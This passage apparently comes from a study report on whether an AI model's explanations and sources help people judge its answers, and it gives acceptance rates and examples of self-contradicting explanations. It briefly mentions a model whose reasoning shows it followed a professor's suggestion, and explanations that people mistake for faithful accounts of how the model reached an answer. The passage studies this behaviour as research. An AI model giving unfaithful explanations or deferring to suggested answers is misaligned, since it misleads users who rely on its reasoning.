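| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong, while sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. People often accepted wrong answers, partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

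If these rates stayed the same, people would do better with sources alone when the model was right less than about 57% of the time, and better with both sources and an explanation when it was right more often. Explanations that a company added because they helped on familiar questions might therefore do harm after a shift. The experiment did not include confidence scores, so it does not show whether explanations or sources would add anything to them.

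Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. This is weaker evidence than the main results, because the contradictions came from only three questions and the researchers did not add them at random.

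A reader can use the Brazil explanation to check the answer, because 213 million is about half of 430 million. This check works whether or not the model used those numbers, and regardless of its accuracy on earlier questions. If the reasoning shows that the model followed a professor's suggestion, the reader learns what influenced the model but not which answer is right. An engineer could use that information to find a fault in the model, but a reader would still have to answer the question another way.

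People easily mistake a model's explanation for an account of how it reached its answer. In a smaller study by Kim and colleagues, nine of 16 people using ChatGPT thought its explanations were at least partly faithful to that process. Checking also takes effort, and in the main experiment 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When the model was wrong, people were right 37.0% of the time if they had opened a source and 24.2% if they had not, although those who chose to look may have been more careful anyway.
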